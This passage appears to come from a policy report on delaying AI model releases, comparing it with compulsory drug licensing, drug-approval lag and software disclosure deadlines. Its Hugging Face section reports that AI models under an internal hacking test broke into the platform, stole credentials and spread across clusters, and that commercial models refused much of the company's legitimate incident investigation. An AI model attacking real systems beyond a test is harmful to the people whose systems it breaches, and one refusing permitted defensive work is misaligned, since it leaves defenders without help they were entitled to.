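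A delay before hosted access raises a different question, whether the First Amendment protects a model's output, because the public would receive the model's answers but not its weights. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' editorial choices in training a model. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, also wants courts to apply their most demanding test. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no speech right to receive it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect output as the speech of the person using the model. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

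If the First Amendment applies, the outcome would depend largely on how Congress wrote the law. A rule based on what a model can do, regardless of the ideas it expresses, would probably need only to serve an important government interest by reasonable means. A rule aimed at particular content would need a compelling interest and would have to be closely tailored to it. Mark and Scher think preventing AI-assisted biological weapons could qualify as compelling, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

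A delay that covered only a model's hacking ability would fit its purpose better, though that is hard to arrange for open-weight models. Comparable foreign models would weaken the government's case. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An American developer could likewise argue that a delay protects nobody once an equivalent Chinese model is online.

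Courts also distrust speech permit systems that give officials too much discretion. Mark and Scher list four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Even if the length of the delay were fixed, an agency's decisions about which models are covered would need these safeguards.

### Limits on agency power

An agency that imposed a general release delay under existing law would risk having it struck down in court. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a rule of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, and warn that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

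In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, which made unclear statutes riskier for agencies. The FDA had benefited from such deference in the Vyvanse case. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and a release-delay statute would need to do this for "covered capability".

The June directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a weaker legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. The first was a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

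The main dispute was whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the weights. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought the existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's claim to authority over weights plausible but its claim to authority over remote use doubtful.

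The government could argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer of technology because rivals can distil the model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, yet the export rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

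On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the directive. The company had developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026) reports that Legion argued the directive exceeded the export-control and emergency-powers statutes and broke the law on agency procedure. The government lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers. The suit therefore left the directive's legality undecided. A statute that delayed every new covered model would be easier to test in court, because each new release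 would raise the dispute again.

Anthropic's own lawsuits concern a separate action, the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California called that label unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. The rulings show that judges can disagree over a national security claim about the same company, but they do not decide whether the government may delay a model's release.

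### What EU law would require

The EU would need a basis in its treaties for a release delay, most likely its power to set common rules for the internal market. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, property and the freedom to run a business. A law may limit these rights if it is clear, pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. A developer could argue that a fixed delay fails the last condition if it continues after the danger has passed. The EU could defend the delay more easily if the law allowed models shown to be safe to be released early.

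The AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. That power depends on the risks of the particular model, so a uniform waiting period would probably need new legislation. A lawsuit against an EU measure does not suspend it automatically. A developer that wants a suspension must ask the court for one and show both an arguable case and an urgent risk of serious harm.

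## Compulsory licensing and early access

A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make or use a patented product without the owner's consent, normally in return for payment. Countries use it to get cheaper copies of a drug before its patent expires. A release delay would need a similar exception for hospitals, software maintainers and others who urgently need an AI capability before the public gets it.

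### The rules in TRIPS

Article 31 of TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, lets a government license a patent on these main conditions:

- The applicant must first try to get a licence from the owner on reasonable terms. The government can skip this step in an emergency, or if the use is public and non-commercial.
- The licence is non-exclusive, and its scope and duration must match its purpose.
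- The copies must go mainly to the domestic market.
- The owner receives adequate payment and can ask a court or other independent body to review both the licence and the amount.

A government can issue a compulsory licence without an emergency. The Doha Declaration, which WTO ministers adopted in November 2001, confirmed that each country may choose its own grounds for a licence and decide what counts as an emergency.

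The domestic-market condition left out countries without drug factories. They could license a patent but had nobody to make the drug, and a foreign factory could not get a licence to produce mainly for export. In August 2003, WTO members agreed on a waiver, which became Article 31bis of TRIPS in 2017. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much, and the exporting country licenses a manufacturer to make that quantity. The manufacturer must give the product a distinctive label or appearance, so that traders can't easily divert it to richer markets.

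### How often governments have used licences

Beall and Kuhn (2012), in *Trends in Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals Since the Doha Declaration*, searched media, academic and legal databases for every case since 1995 in which a WTO member had publicly considered or announced a compulsory licence. They found 34 possible episodes and verified government involvement in 24, across 17 countries. Most dated from 2003 to 2005 and concerned HIV drugs. Activity fell sharply after 2006, and they thought it unlikely to recover.

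't Hoen and colleagues (2018) found far more in *Medicine Procurement and the Use of Flexibilities in the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*. They counted 100 cases of compulsory licensing or government use between 2001 and 2016, and 40 cases in which the poorest countries relied on their exemption from enforcing drug patents. A few other measures brought the total to 176 cases in 89 countries, and governments carried out 152 of them.

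The two counts differ mainly because 't Hoen and colleagues also used procurement records, such as letters in which a government told a supplier it would not enforce a patent. Such letters rarely make the news, so a media search misses them. 't Hoen and colleagues also cover five more years and can count several cases where Beall and Kuhn would count one episode. The larger count is probably a better guide to how often countries bought generics this way, and the smaller one to how often they publicly challenged a drug company.

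### Four licences

| Drug and country | Owner's price | Price of the copy | Payment to the owner | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efavirenz (HIV), Brazil, 2007 | $1.59 a tablet | $0.45 a tablet | 1.5 percent of the copy's price | Two months from licence to first imports |
| Sorafenib (cancer), India, 2012 | 280,428 rupees a month | 8,880 rupees a month | 6 percent of sales, later 7 | Seven months from application to licence |
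| Three-drug HIV tablet, Canada to Rwanda, 2007 | No single original product | $0.195 a tablet | Set by a formula, at under 1 percent | 14 months from Rwanda's notice to first shipment |
| Dolutegravir (HIV), Colombia, 2024 | About $1,200 a year | About $44 a year | Compensation under Andean patent rules | Almost 11 months from first step to licence |

Brazil asked Merck for the price Thailand paid for efavirenz, $0.65 a tablet. Merck offered $1.10, and in May 2007 President Lula signed a compulsory licence. Indian generics arrived in July, but Brazil's own state laboratory delivered no tablets until early 2009. The patent did not contain all the information the laboratory needed to produce the drug on a large scale, and Merck had no duty to provide the rest.

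In India, Bayer had already refused the generic company Natco's request for a voluntary licence to sorafenib. The patent office found that Bayer was supplying only about 2 percent of the patients who needed the drug. Bayer's appeals lasted until December 2014, but Natco could sell its copy in the meantime. The 7 percent royalty gave Bayer about 620 rupees for each month of treatment that Natco sold, while Bayer's own price was more than 280,000 rupees a month.

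Canada passed its export law in 2004, and the generic company Apotex developed a tablet combining three HIV drugs to export under it. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007. Canada granted the licence that September, about two weeks after Apotex applied. Apotex still had to win Rwanda's tender, and the first tablets left Canada in September 2008. The licence covered 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. Bolivia tried to import a Covid-19 vaccine the same way in 2021, but Canada never cleared the vaccine for export under its law.

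Colombia's first compulsory licence for any drug was for dolutegravir. The drug's owner, ViiV Healthcare, had allowed generic companies to supply many poorer countries, but not Colombia.

### Threats and retaliation

A government can get a lower price without issuing a licence, so a count of issued licences leaves out some of the savings. In 2001 Brazil announced that it would license the HIV drug nelfinavir, and Roche cut the price by 40 percent. After the anthrax attacks in the United States that autumn, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer lowered its price to the government from $1.77 a tablet to $0.95.

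Companies and their home governments can make threats too. After Thailand licensed several drugs in 2006 and 2007, Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines there. The United States moved Thailand to its priority watch list for intellectual property and cited the licences as one reason. In 2016 Colombia was considering a licence for the leukaemia drug imatinib when its embassy in Washington warned that American objections could endanger funding for the Colombian peace process. Colombia cut the drug's price by decree and did not issue the licence. Fear of retaliation may explain some of the decline Beall and Kuhn found, although falling prices for HIV drugs also reduced the need for licences.

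### When data exclusivity blocks a licensed drug

A compulsory licence removes the patent barrier but doesn't give the copy regulatory approval. If data exclusivity is still running, the licensee must repeat the original company's trials or wait. Romania faced this problem in 2016, when it considered a compulsory licence for the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir. The EU had approved the drug in January 2014, so a generic applicant could not have relied on the original trial data until January 2022 or sold its copy until January 2024.

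*Regulation (EU) 2025/2645 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) has since created an EU-wide licence for emergencies. It has been in force since 19 January 2026, according to the legal directory Chambers. The European Commission can issue a licence only if the EU has formally declared a crisis and voluntary agreements can't secure supply in time. The licence specifies the licensee and a maximum quantity, and it expires automatically when the crisis ends. Exports are illegal, except under the separate rules for countries with public health problems.

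The Commission sets the payment case by case. It considers the licensee's expected revenue, what the two sides would have agreed to voluntarily, any public funding for the invention, and how much of its research cost the owner has already recovered.

The regulation does not itself suspend data exclusivity. Data protection could make a licence ineffective, according to its preamble, which leaves the remedy to the EU's pharmaceutical law. The compromise text of the medicines reform provides that remedy by lifting data protection only for the company licensed under the new regulation, and only for the licence's duration and territory, according to Crowell & Moring's *The New EU "Pharma Package"*. The Commission's original proposal, which appears among amendments by the MEPs González Casares and Wölken, covered licences from any "relevant authority in the Union" in a public health emergency.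 A country that licenses a drug purely under national law may therefore get less help from the final version.

Most of the reform applies only from December 2028, as EPTRI notes, almost three years after the crisis regulation took effect. Suppose the EU declares a health emergency in March 2028 and the Commission licenses a company to copy Halvorin, the invented drug that the EU approved in February 2027. The patent would no longer stop the company, but the regulator probably could not use Halvorin's trial data until February 2035. If the emergency came in March 2029 and the new suspension covered Halvorin, the regulator could use the data immediately. When the emergency ended, data exclusivity would apply again and still expire in February 2035, because under the regulation's preamble a suspension should not lengthen the original period.

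Neither law solves the problem Brazil's laboratory had. The crisis regulation states that it creates no duty to disclose trade secrets, so a licensee may have the right to make a drug without knowing how to make it well.

The medicines reform also penalises companies that leave a country without supply. Under the compromise text, a member state can ask a company to bring a protected drug to its market. If the company hasn't done so within three years, it loses market protection there, and regulators may start reviewing copies from the sixth year of data protection, according to Sidley's *EU Pharma Package*. The company has a defence if the cause was outside its control. The penalty doesn't depend on a declared emergency, though three years is too slow for one.

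### The Hugging Face attack

When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was attacked in July 2026, its defenders needed an AI capability that the commercial models they tried would not provide. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). An AI agent system broke in through the software that processes datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal computer clusters.

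According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company responded by trying to have AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, work out what had happened and identify the stolen credentials. It first used leading commercial models, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

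Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. The attack data and the credentials in the log stayed within the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

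On 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried it out during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which it had reduced their refusals. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted defenders more freedom to use its models for security work.

Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said that no leading provider gave legitimate investigators a verified way around the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. OpenAI's programme suggests that she overstated this. But a programme that admits a company after an attack can't help in the first days of the investigation, when the company most needs to know which credentials it has lost.

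The attack is only indirect evidence about release delays, because the work was stopped by safeguards on Opus and Fable, which were already on sale. Hugging Face also had unusual expertise and computing power, and its business depends on open models. Still, a delay could have had the same result. GLM-5.2 had come out only in June, so if a six-month delay on open weights had applied to it and Z.ai had complied, Hugging Face would have had to use an older, less capable model, though that might have been good enough to read logs.

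### Exemptions and orders

An early-access rule for AI would have to handle two situations. In the first, the developer is willing to give access but the delay forbids it, so the government only has to grant an exemption and needs no power over the developer's property. In the second, which is the only one that resembles compulsory licensing, the developer refuses, perhaps because the applicant is a competitor or can't pay.

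The first situation would probably be more common. OpenAI, for example, wanted to open GPT-5.6 to everyone sooner than the government did. A drug company opposes a compulsory licence because it brings in a cheaper rival, but an AI developer that admits an extra hospital usually gains a customer. The developer might object only if it feared blame for misuse, or if the hospital paid less than other restricted customers.

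The EU's penalty for not supplying a drug would not work for AI. If a developer refused to serve defenders and the government punished it by ending the delay, the developer could sell to everyone sooner, which is usually what it wants, so a law would need to use fines instead.

Speed matters more here than in drug licensing. Under the fastest of the four licences, drugs arrived two months after the government issued it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted four days. An agency could not assess an unknown applicant in four days, so it would have to check likely applicants in advance and keep a register of them.

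Suppose selected defenders receive a model called Larkspur on 12 April 2027, and its public release is due on 12 October. On 5 July, attackers break into a hospital group that is on the register but is not a selected defender.

1. The hospital reports the attack to the agency and asks for help analysing it.
2. The agency confirms the report the same day and issues an order for 30 days of access.
3. The developer opens an account for the hospital's named security staff and relaxes the safeguards that would block attack records.
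4. The developer logs the account's use and can suspend it if someone starts attacking other systems.
5. The access ends on 4 August unless the agency renews it.

Most of these limits have a counterpart in the EU's crisis regulation, which also requires a named licensee that can use the licence quickly and forbids it to pass the licence on. The regulation's fines would be too small, though. A licensee that breaks the rules pays at most €300,000, or €50,000 if it is a small or medium-sized company, plus daily penalties until it complies. If approved organisations would pay $1 million a month for Larkspur, someone who resold emergency access could still profit after paying a fine of that size.

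Maintainers of widely used software would need a different test, because they need a model to find flaws before an attack. Thirty days of emergency access would not have been enough for PHP's maintainers, who took 71 days. Such maintainers should be among the selected defenders from the first day, and the emergency route should cover any the original selection missed.

### Hosted access or the weights

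The order could give the hospital an account on the developer's computers or a copy of the model's weights.

| | Hosted emergency access | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The developer can close the account | Nobody can be sure that the recipient has deleted every copy |
| Security of the model | Weights stay with the developer | Each recipient is another place from which attackers can steal them |
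| Security of the user's data | The developer may see attack records and credentials | Data can stay with the recipient |
| Know-how | The developer runs the model | The recipient needs suitable chips and people who can run the model safely |
| Payment | A price for actual use | Must also cover the risk of a leak |

Compulsory drug licences rely on controls that would not work for model weights. Under the EU regulation, a licensee must normally make its tablets look different from the original, customs officers can stop exports, and the Commission can make the licensee dispose of leftover stock. A copied weights file is identical to the original, and anyone who has it can send it abroad in minutes.

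A patent licence also relies on the invention being public. The patent describes the drug, and other manufacturers can often work out how to make it, though this may take time, as it did in Brazil. Model weights are secret, and permission to use them is useless without the file. The government would therefore have to order the developer to hand it over, and the developer could then claim that the government had taken its property.

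The risk of a leak greatly raises the fair payment for a copy of the weights. Suppose Larkspur's developer expects $150 million a month from public sales, or $1.8 billion in the first year, and a leak would eliminate all of it. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the expected loss per copy is $18 million. Hosted access costs $1 million a month at the restricted price, and the developer might accept much less from a hospital under attack. The leak figures are invented, and they leave out the harm attackers could do with Larkspur, which would probably be greater than the developer's loss.

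The main argument for providing weights instead of hosted access is that it protects the user's data. Commey notes that hosted access can expose what users send to the provider. A hospital's records of an attack may include patients' details and working passwords, and the developer can't easily promise both to monitor for misuse and to read none of this data. The developer might also be the source of the attack, as OpenAI was in July. Hosted access can also fail if the attack has cut the hospital off from the internet.

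The hospital could avoid most of these problems by removing passwords and patient details before using the hosted model, and by keeping an older open-weight model for records that must stay inside. A government could also run Larkspur in its own secure data centre and analyse the records there. That would put the weights in one more place instead of hundreds, though some companies would not want to show a government their internal systems. Emergency orders should normally grant hosted access, and provide copies of the weights only to the few public agencies that can protect them.

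### Foreign governments

A foreign government that wants early access has less power over an AI developer than over a drug company. Patents are national, so Brazil was able to license Merck's Brazilian patent and buy efavirenz from India. It could not do the same with Larkspur if the weights were on American computers and no other company had them. Brazil could only make access a condition of doing business in its market. The EU is a large enough market to try that, but a small country risks losing future models, as Thailand lost Abbott's new medicines.

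The country that imposes the delay could offer access instead. For a hosted model this would be technically easy, because the developer can open an account for a hospital in Kigali as quickly as for one in Boston. Rwanda waited 14 months for notices, licences, a tender and production, while hosted access would need only the legal steps. But governments could still block foreign access, as the American directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. An emergency route for foreigners would therefore need a prior agreement between governments, with a shared register of defenders and a rule that export controls do not override the agreement without a stated reason.

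## What waiting costs, and who pays

Emergency access would help only a few organisations, and everyone else would go without the capability until the delay ended. Research on slow drug approval provides the best evidence of what people lose during this kind of wait.

Drug exclusivity is a weaker guide than slow approval because exclusivity mainly raises prices, while slow approval keeps a drug from nearly everyone. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economics paper, covers both barriers. After the United States made it easier in 2017 for generics to enter the market, more did and prices fell. Faster vaccine approval in 2020 gave people a product they would otherwise have gone without, with unprecedented net benefits.

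Drug approval is an imperfect comparison. The FDA uses the waiting time to learn whether a drug works, and it rejects some drugs, whereas a release delay would only postpone a model.

### The drug lag

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, the economist whom drug companies later cited in their campaign for longer patents, estimated the cost of the 1962 law on proof of effectiveness. He reasoned that if companies had been selling useless drugs before the law, doctors would have stopped prescribing them once they found out. He therefore compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later, and found little difference. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, gives the resulting estimates:

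- Patients saved about $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs.
- They lost $300 million to $400 million a year because fewer new drugs appeared and companies could tell doctors less about them.
- They lost another $50 million a year because existing drugs had less competition.

Peltzman estimated the net loss at $250 million to $350 million a year. He also estimated that a two-year delay to the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have cost the United States $2 billion and caused 13,000 more deaths there.

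At Senate hearings that year, the FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady. Peltzman objected that the agency's list of important drugs was subjective. His own method is weaker where it assumes that doctors discover within four years whether a drug works, because, as Seidman notes, doctors learn little from their own patients without large controlled experiments. An economist on a government review panel later concluded that the evidence could not settle the law's overall effect on consumers.

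Senators also pressed Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked, which he declined to do because he was not a pharmacologist. William Wardell, who was one, compared 180 drugs that came out in Britain or the United States between 1962 and 1971. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, report these results:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries that came out there first | 43, by 2.8 years on average | 25, by 2.4 years on average |
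| Drugs sold only there at the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |

Another 14 drugs came out in both countries in the same year.

The missing drugs included a safer type of sleeping pill, which Britain had for five years while the FDA had not approved it for that use. Wardell and Lasagna estimate that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills in a five-year period, and that the safer type could have prevented about a third of these deaths. The estimate assumes that American doctors would have switched as readily as doctors in New Zealand, where an official body recommended the change.

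Britain also suffered more harm from new drugs. In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (1974), Wardell judged this harm very small compared with the harm from all drugs, and concluded that Britain had gained on balance. He partly credited Britain's closer monitoring of drugs after they went on sale. Companies choose where to launch first, so regulation may not explain the whole gap.

The FDA told the Senate in 1973 that Americans were not missing any significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. A year later its head of drug regulation conceded that some foreign drugs offered gains in safety, effectiveness or convenience. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the lag had continued, averaging 1.9 years in both of the five-year periods it compared, although the numbers of drugs sold only in Britain (70) and only in the United States (54) had become more equal.

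### Faster review and Vioxx

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and the agency has committed to deadlines for its decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, weighed the value of getting drugs sooner against the harm from drugs that later left the market. They estimated a net gain of $14 billion to $31 billion, with $7 billion to $20 billion going to consumers and the rest to drug companies.

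The result depends heavily on one drug. Vioxx, an arthritis treatment, went on sale in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA, but such reports miss many cases. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues compared heart attacks among members of a California health plan who took Vioxx or similar painkillers. Their national estimate implies between 38,720 and 61,600 deaths. At the values Philipson and colleagues put on a year of life, those deaths would cost $32 billion to $232 billion, more than the entire gain from faster review.

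An FDA official dismissed Graham's figure because it came from a model with too many assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. But the dispute shows how one bad approval could cancel out years of benefits from faster reviews. An AI regulator would face the same risk, especially when approving models with open weights.

Regulators also have a reason to wait too long. Seidman points out that a harmful drug has identifiable victims, whereas people who would have benefited from a drug that isn't available rarely know it. An FDA commissioner in the 1970s said he could not find any congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. Similarly, investigators might trace an attack to a newly released AI model, but a small company that was hacked during a delay would seldom know that the restricted model could have found the security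 flaw first.

### AI models that reached Europe late

The best evidence on late access to AI comes from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7 percent.

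The two percentages count both late and missing releases, so they do not measure the average wait. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while the model ranked highest, but European developers could build on it from the same day as Americans. Meta withheld or delayed about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies.

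GovAI found 68 cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. GovAI relied on public sources, including companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that its product was not ready.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially as applied to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models. The UK has similar data protection rules, but the EU had a higher rate of delays, which GovAI attributes to tougher enforcement and slower guidance. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, notes the lack of strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays. However, the act's rules for general-purpose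 models applied during only the last ten months covered by the data, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

Delays became less common, perhaps because regulators clarified the rules. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from Europe. Restricted access became the larger obstacle, and in June the American directive against Anthropic's models cut off Europeans along with everyone else.

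GovAI's study measures access but does not estimate what Europeans lost by waiting. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes co-author John Lidiard urging policymakers to count late access as a drawback when they design AI rules. A release delay would postpone every covered model on purpose, so its drafters could not treat the lost access as a side effect.

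### Who loses and who gains

The losses depend on whether the delay applies to public hosted access or only to open weights.

| Group | Delay before public hosted access | Delay before open weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Approved customers | Gain a head start on attackers and competitors | Little change |
| Excluded defenders | Cannot use the model to find their own flaws | Can use the hosted model if its safeguards allow security work |
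| Independent researchers | Cannot test the model without approval | Can test its answers but cannot inspect or alter the weights |
| Small firms | May compete with larger firms that have the model | Must rent the model and send their data to its provider |
| Poorer countries | Probably have few approved organisations | Depend longer on foreign providers |
| The developer | Loses public sales, though it may charge high prices for restricted access | Loses little if it sells hosted access, much if it only publishes weights |
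| People at risk of misuse | Gain protection, mainly from amateur attackers | Gain protection if no equivalent open model exists |

Banks competed for access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. JPMorgan had it, and four other large American banks reportedly did too, while banks elsewhere were still asking, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). Anthropic then promised to include British financial institutions, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*. But it left out almost all of them when it expanded the programme to 200 organisations, according to The Executive Brief's *UK banks pivot to OpenAI after Anthropic snubs them from Mythos access*, which is weaker evidence because it is a brief news summary. HSBC and Lloyds reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber instead. A law that delayed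 every equivalent model would have removed that option, unless OpenAI's restricted programme had admitted the two banks.

Excluded organisations get some benefit from restricted access. When an approved company repairs a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the repair is safer. But nobody else will check the programs that a hospital or small bank wrote for itself. In Commey's model, with its starting values, a year's restriction also slowed excluded defenders more than sophisticated attackers. Paying for repairs to shared software would spread the benefits more widely. Anthropic gave $4 million in direct donations for this kind of work, compared with up to $100 million in usage credits for organisations that had access.

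Poorer countries often need small models more than the newest large ones. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on the phone. A release delay would not cover a model like that, but it could postpone later ones, because developers often make small models by compressing or distilling large ones.

### Keeping open models behind the frontier

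In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, argues against deliberately keeping open models behind closed ones. He expects such a gap to create "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential technology from a few companies. They would lose the privacy that open weights give them and the freedom to inspect and adapt a model. By the time he wrote, developers had shared 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

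Brooks accepts that closed models are easier to protect from misuse and that nobody can recall open weights. But he says restrictions need convincing evidence of a serious risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Banks can block fraudulent payments, for example, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check their customers. He thought the best models of 2025 gave criminals a negligible advantage. If governments must act, he would have them require outside testing and a documented release decision, and leave the weights open by default.

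The strongest reply is that a mistaken release can't be undone, while a delayed model can still come out later. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that users had made hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its safeguards, even though OpenAI had postponed the model for more safety tests. They value open models but fear that a single serious misuse could turn the public against openness. They want stricter release conditions for more capable models.

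Kimi K3 has since succeeded in a simulated attack on a company network, which weakens Brooks's claim that the advantage is negligible, at least for hacking. His worry about dependence still applies, because a six-month delay on every new model would always keep the best open models at least six months behind.

The design of the delay affects how far behind open models would fall. If an open model reached a capability five months after the first closed model did, a separate six-month delay for each model would put its release 11 months after the closed model reached that capability. A single delay for all models, starting when the first one reached the capability, would shorten that gap to six months.

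### What a month costs

The public loses little from a month's wait if the delayed model is only slightly better than what people already have. The faster models improve, the larger that difference is. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can complete, measured by how long the work would take a person, doubles every 5.5 months, and that for open models it doubles every 3.9 months.

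If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every d months, a delay of T months leaves the public with models that can handle tasks only 1/2^(T/d) as long as the newest models can. The table shows the advantage of the restricted models.

| Doubling time | One-month delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 months | 1.2 times | 2.9 times | 8.4 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.1 times | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
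| 24 months | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

A model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily worth twice as much. Mozilla found that open and closed models were both good enough for tasks under eight hours, so waiting mainly hurts people with longer or harder work. Faster progress can also make an early release more dangerous, because each new model may give attackers more help.

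A six-month delay is a small part of a drug's life, about 4 percent of the roughly 12 years that American drugs have averaged before approval of their first generic. The drug usually treats the disease just as well after the delay, but patients who died while waiting don't benefit.

An AI model loses its lead much sooner than a drug does. Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest public model for only 84 days before Fable 5.1 replaced it, less than half the length of a six-month delay. If the law delayed all developers equally, Fable 5 could still have had its 84 days, starting six months later. But if foreign rivals did not have to wait, they could have released an equivalent model before those 84 days began.

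## How a delay could end

A law could end a release delay on a fixed date, with or without limited extensions, or when defenders reach a milestone, such as having tested patches in use. It could also end the delay early once an equally capable open-weight model exists.

| Rule | Who must prove what | If the agency does nothing | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody has to prove anything | The delay ends on time | The developer gives defenders poor access and waits for the date |
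| Fixed date with limited extensions | Whoever wants more time must show that particular repairs are nearly finished | The delay ends on the original date | Defenders work slowly and count on an extension, or officials grant one every time |
| Milestone | The developer must show that defenders have installed the repairs | The delay continues indefinitely | Anyone who profits from the delay leaves a few repairs unfinished |
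| Early expiry | The developer must show that an open model matches its own | The delay runs to its normal end | The developer chooses easy tests or helps an ally publish a match |

### Software disclosure deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw, then published the details even if no patch existed. Google's researchers had previously let the company responsible for the software decide when to publish. Under that arrangement, many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019).

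Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a company patched a flaw within 90 days, the details became public 30 days after the patch, so that users could install it first. A flaw patched on day 47, for example, became public on day 77. A company that needed slightly longer than 90 days could ask for a 14-day grace period.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85 percent) within 90 days and another 238 (12 percent) during the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. Over its whole history, it made exceptions for only ten of 2,103 flaws, including Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that stayed private for 216 days.

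Project Zero credits the deadline for much of this and says one company's responses became 40 percent faster over seven years. But a deadline can't guarantee a repair. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

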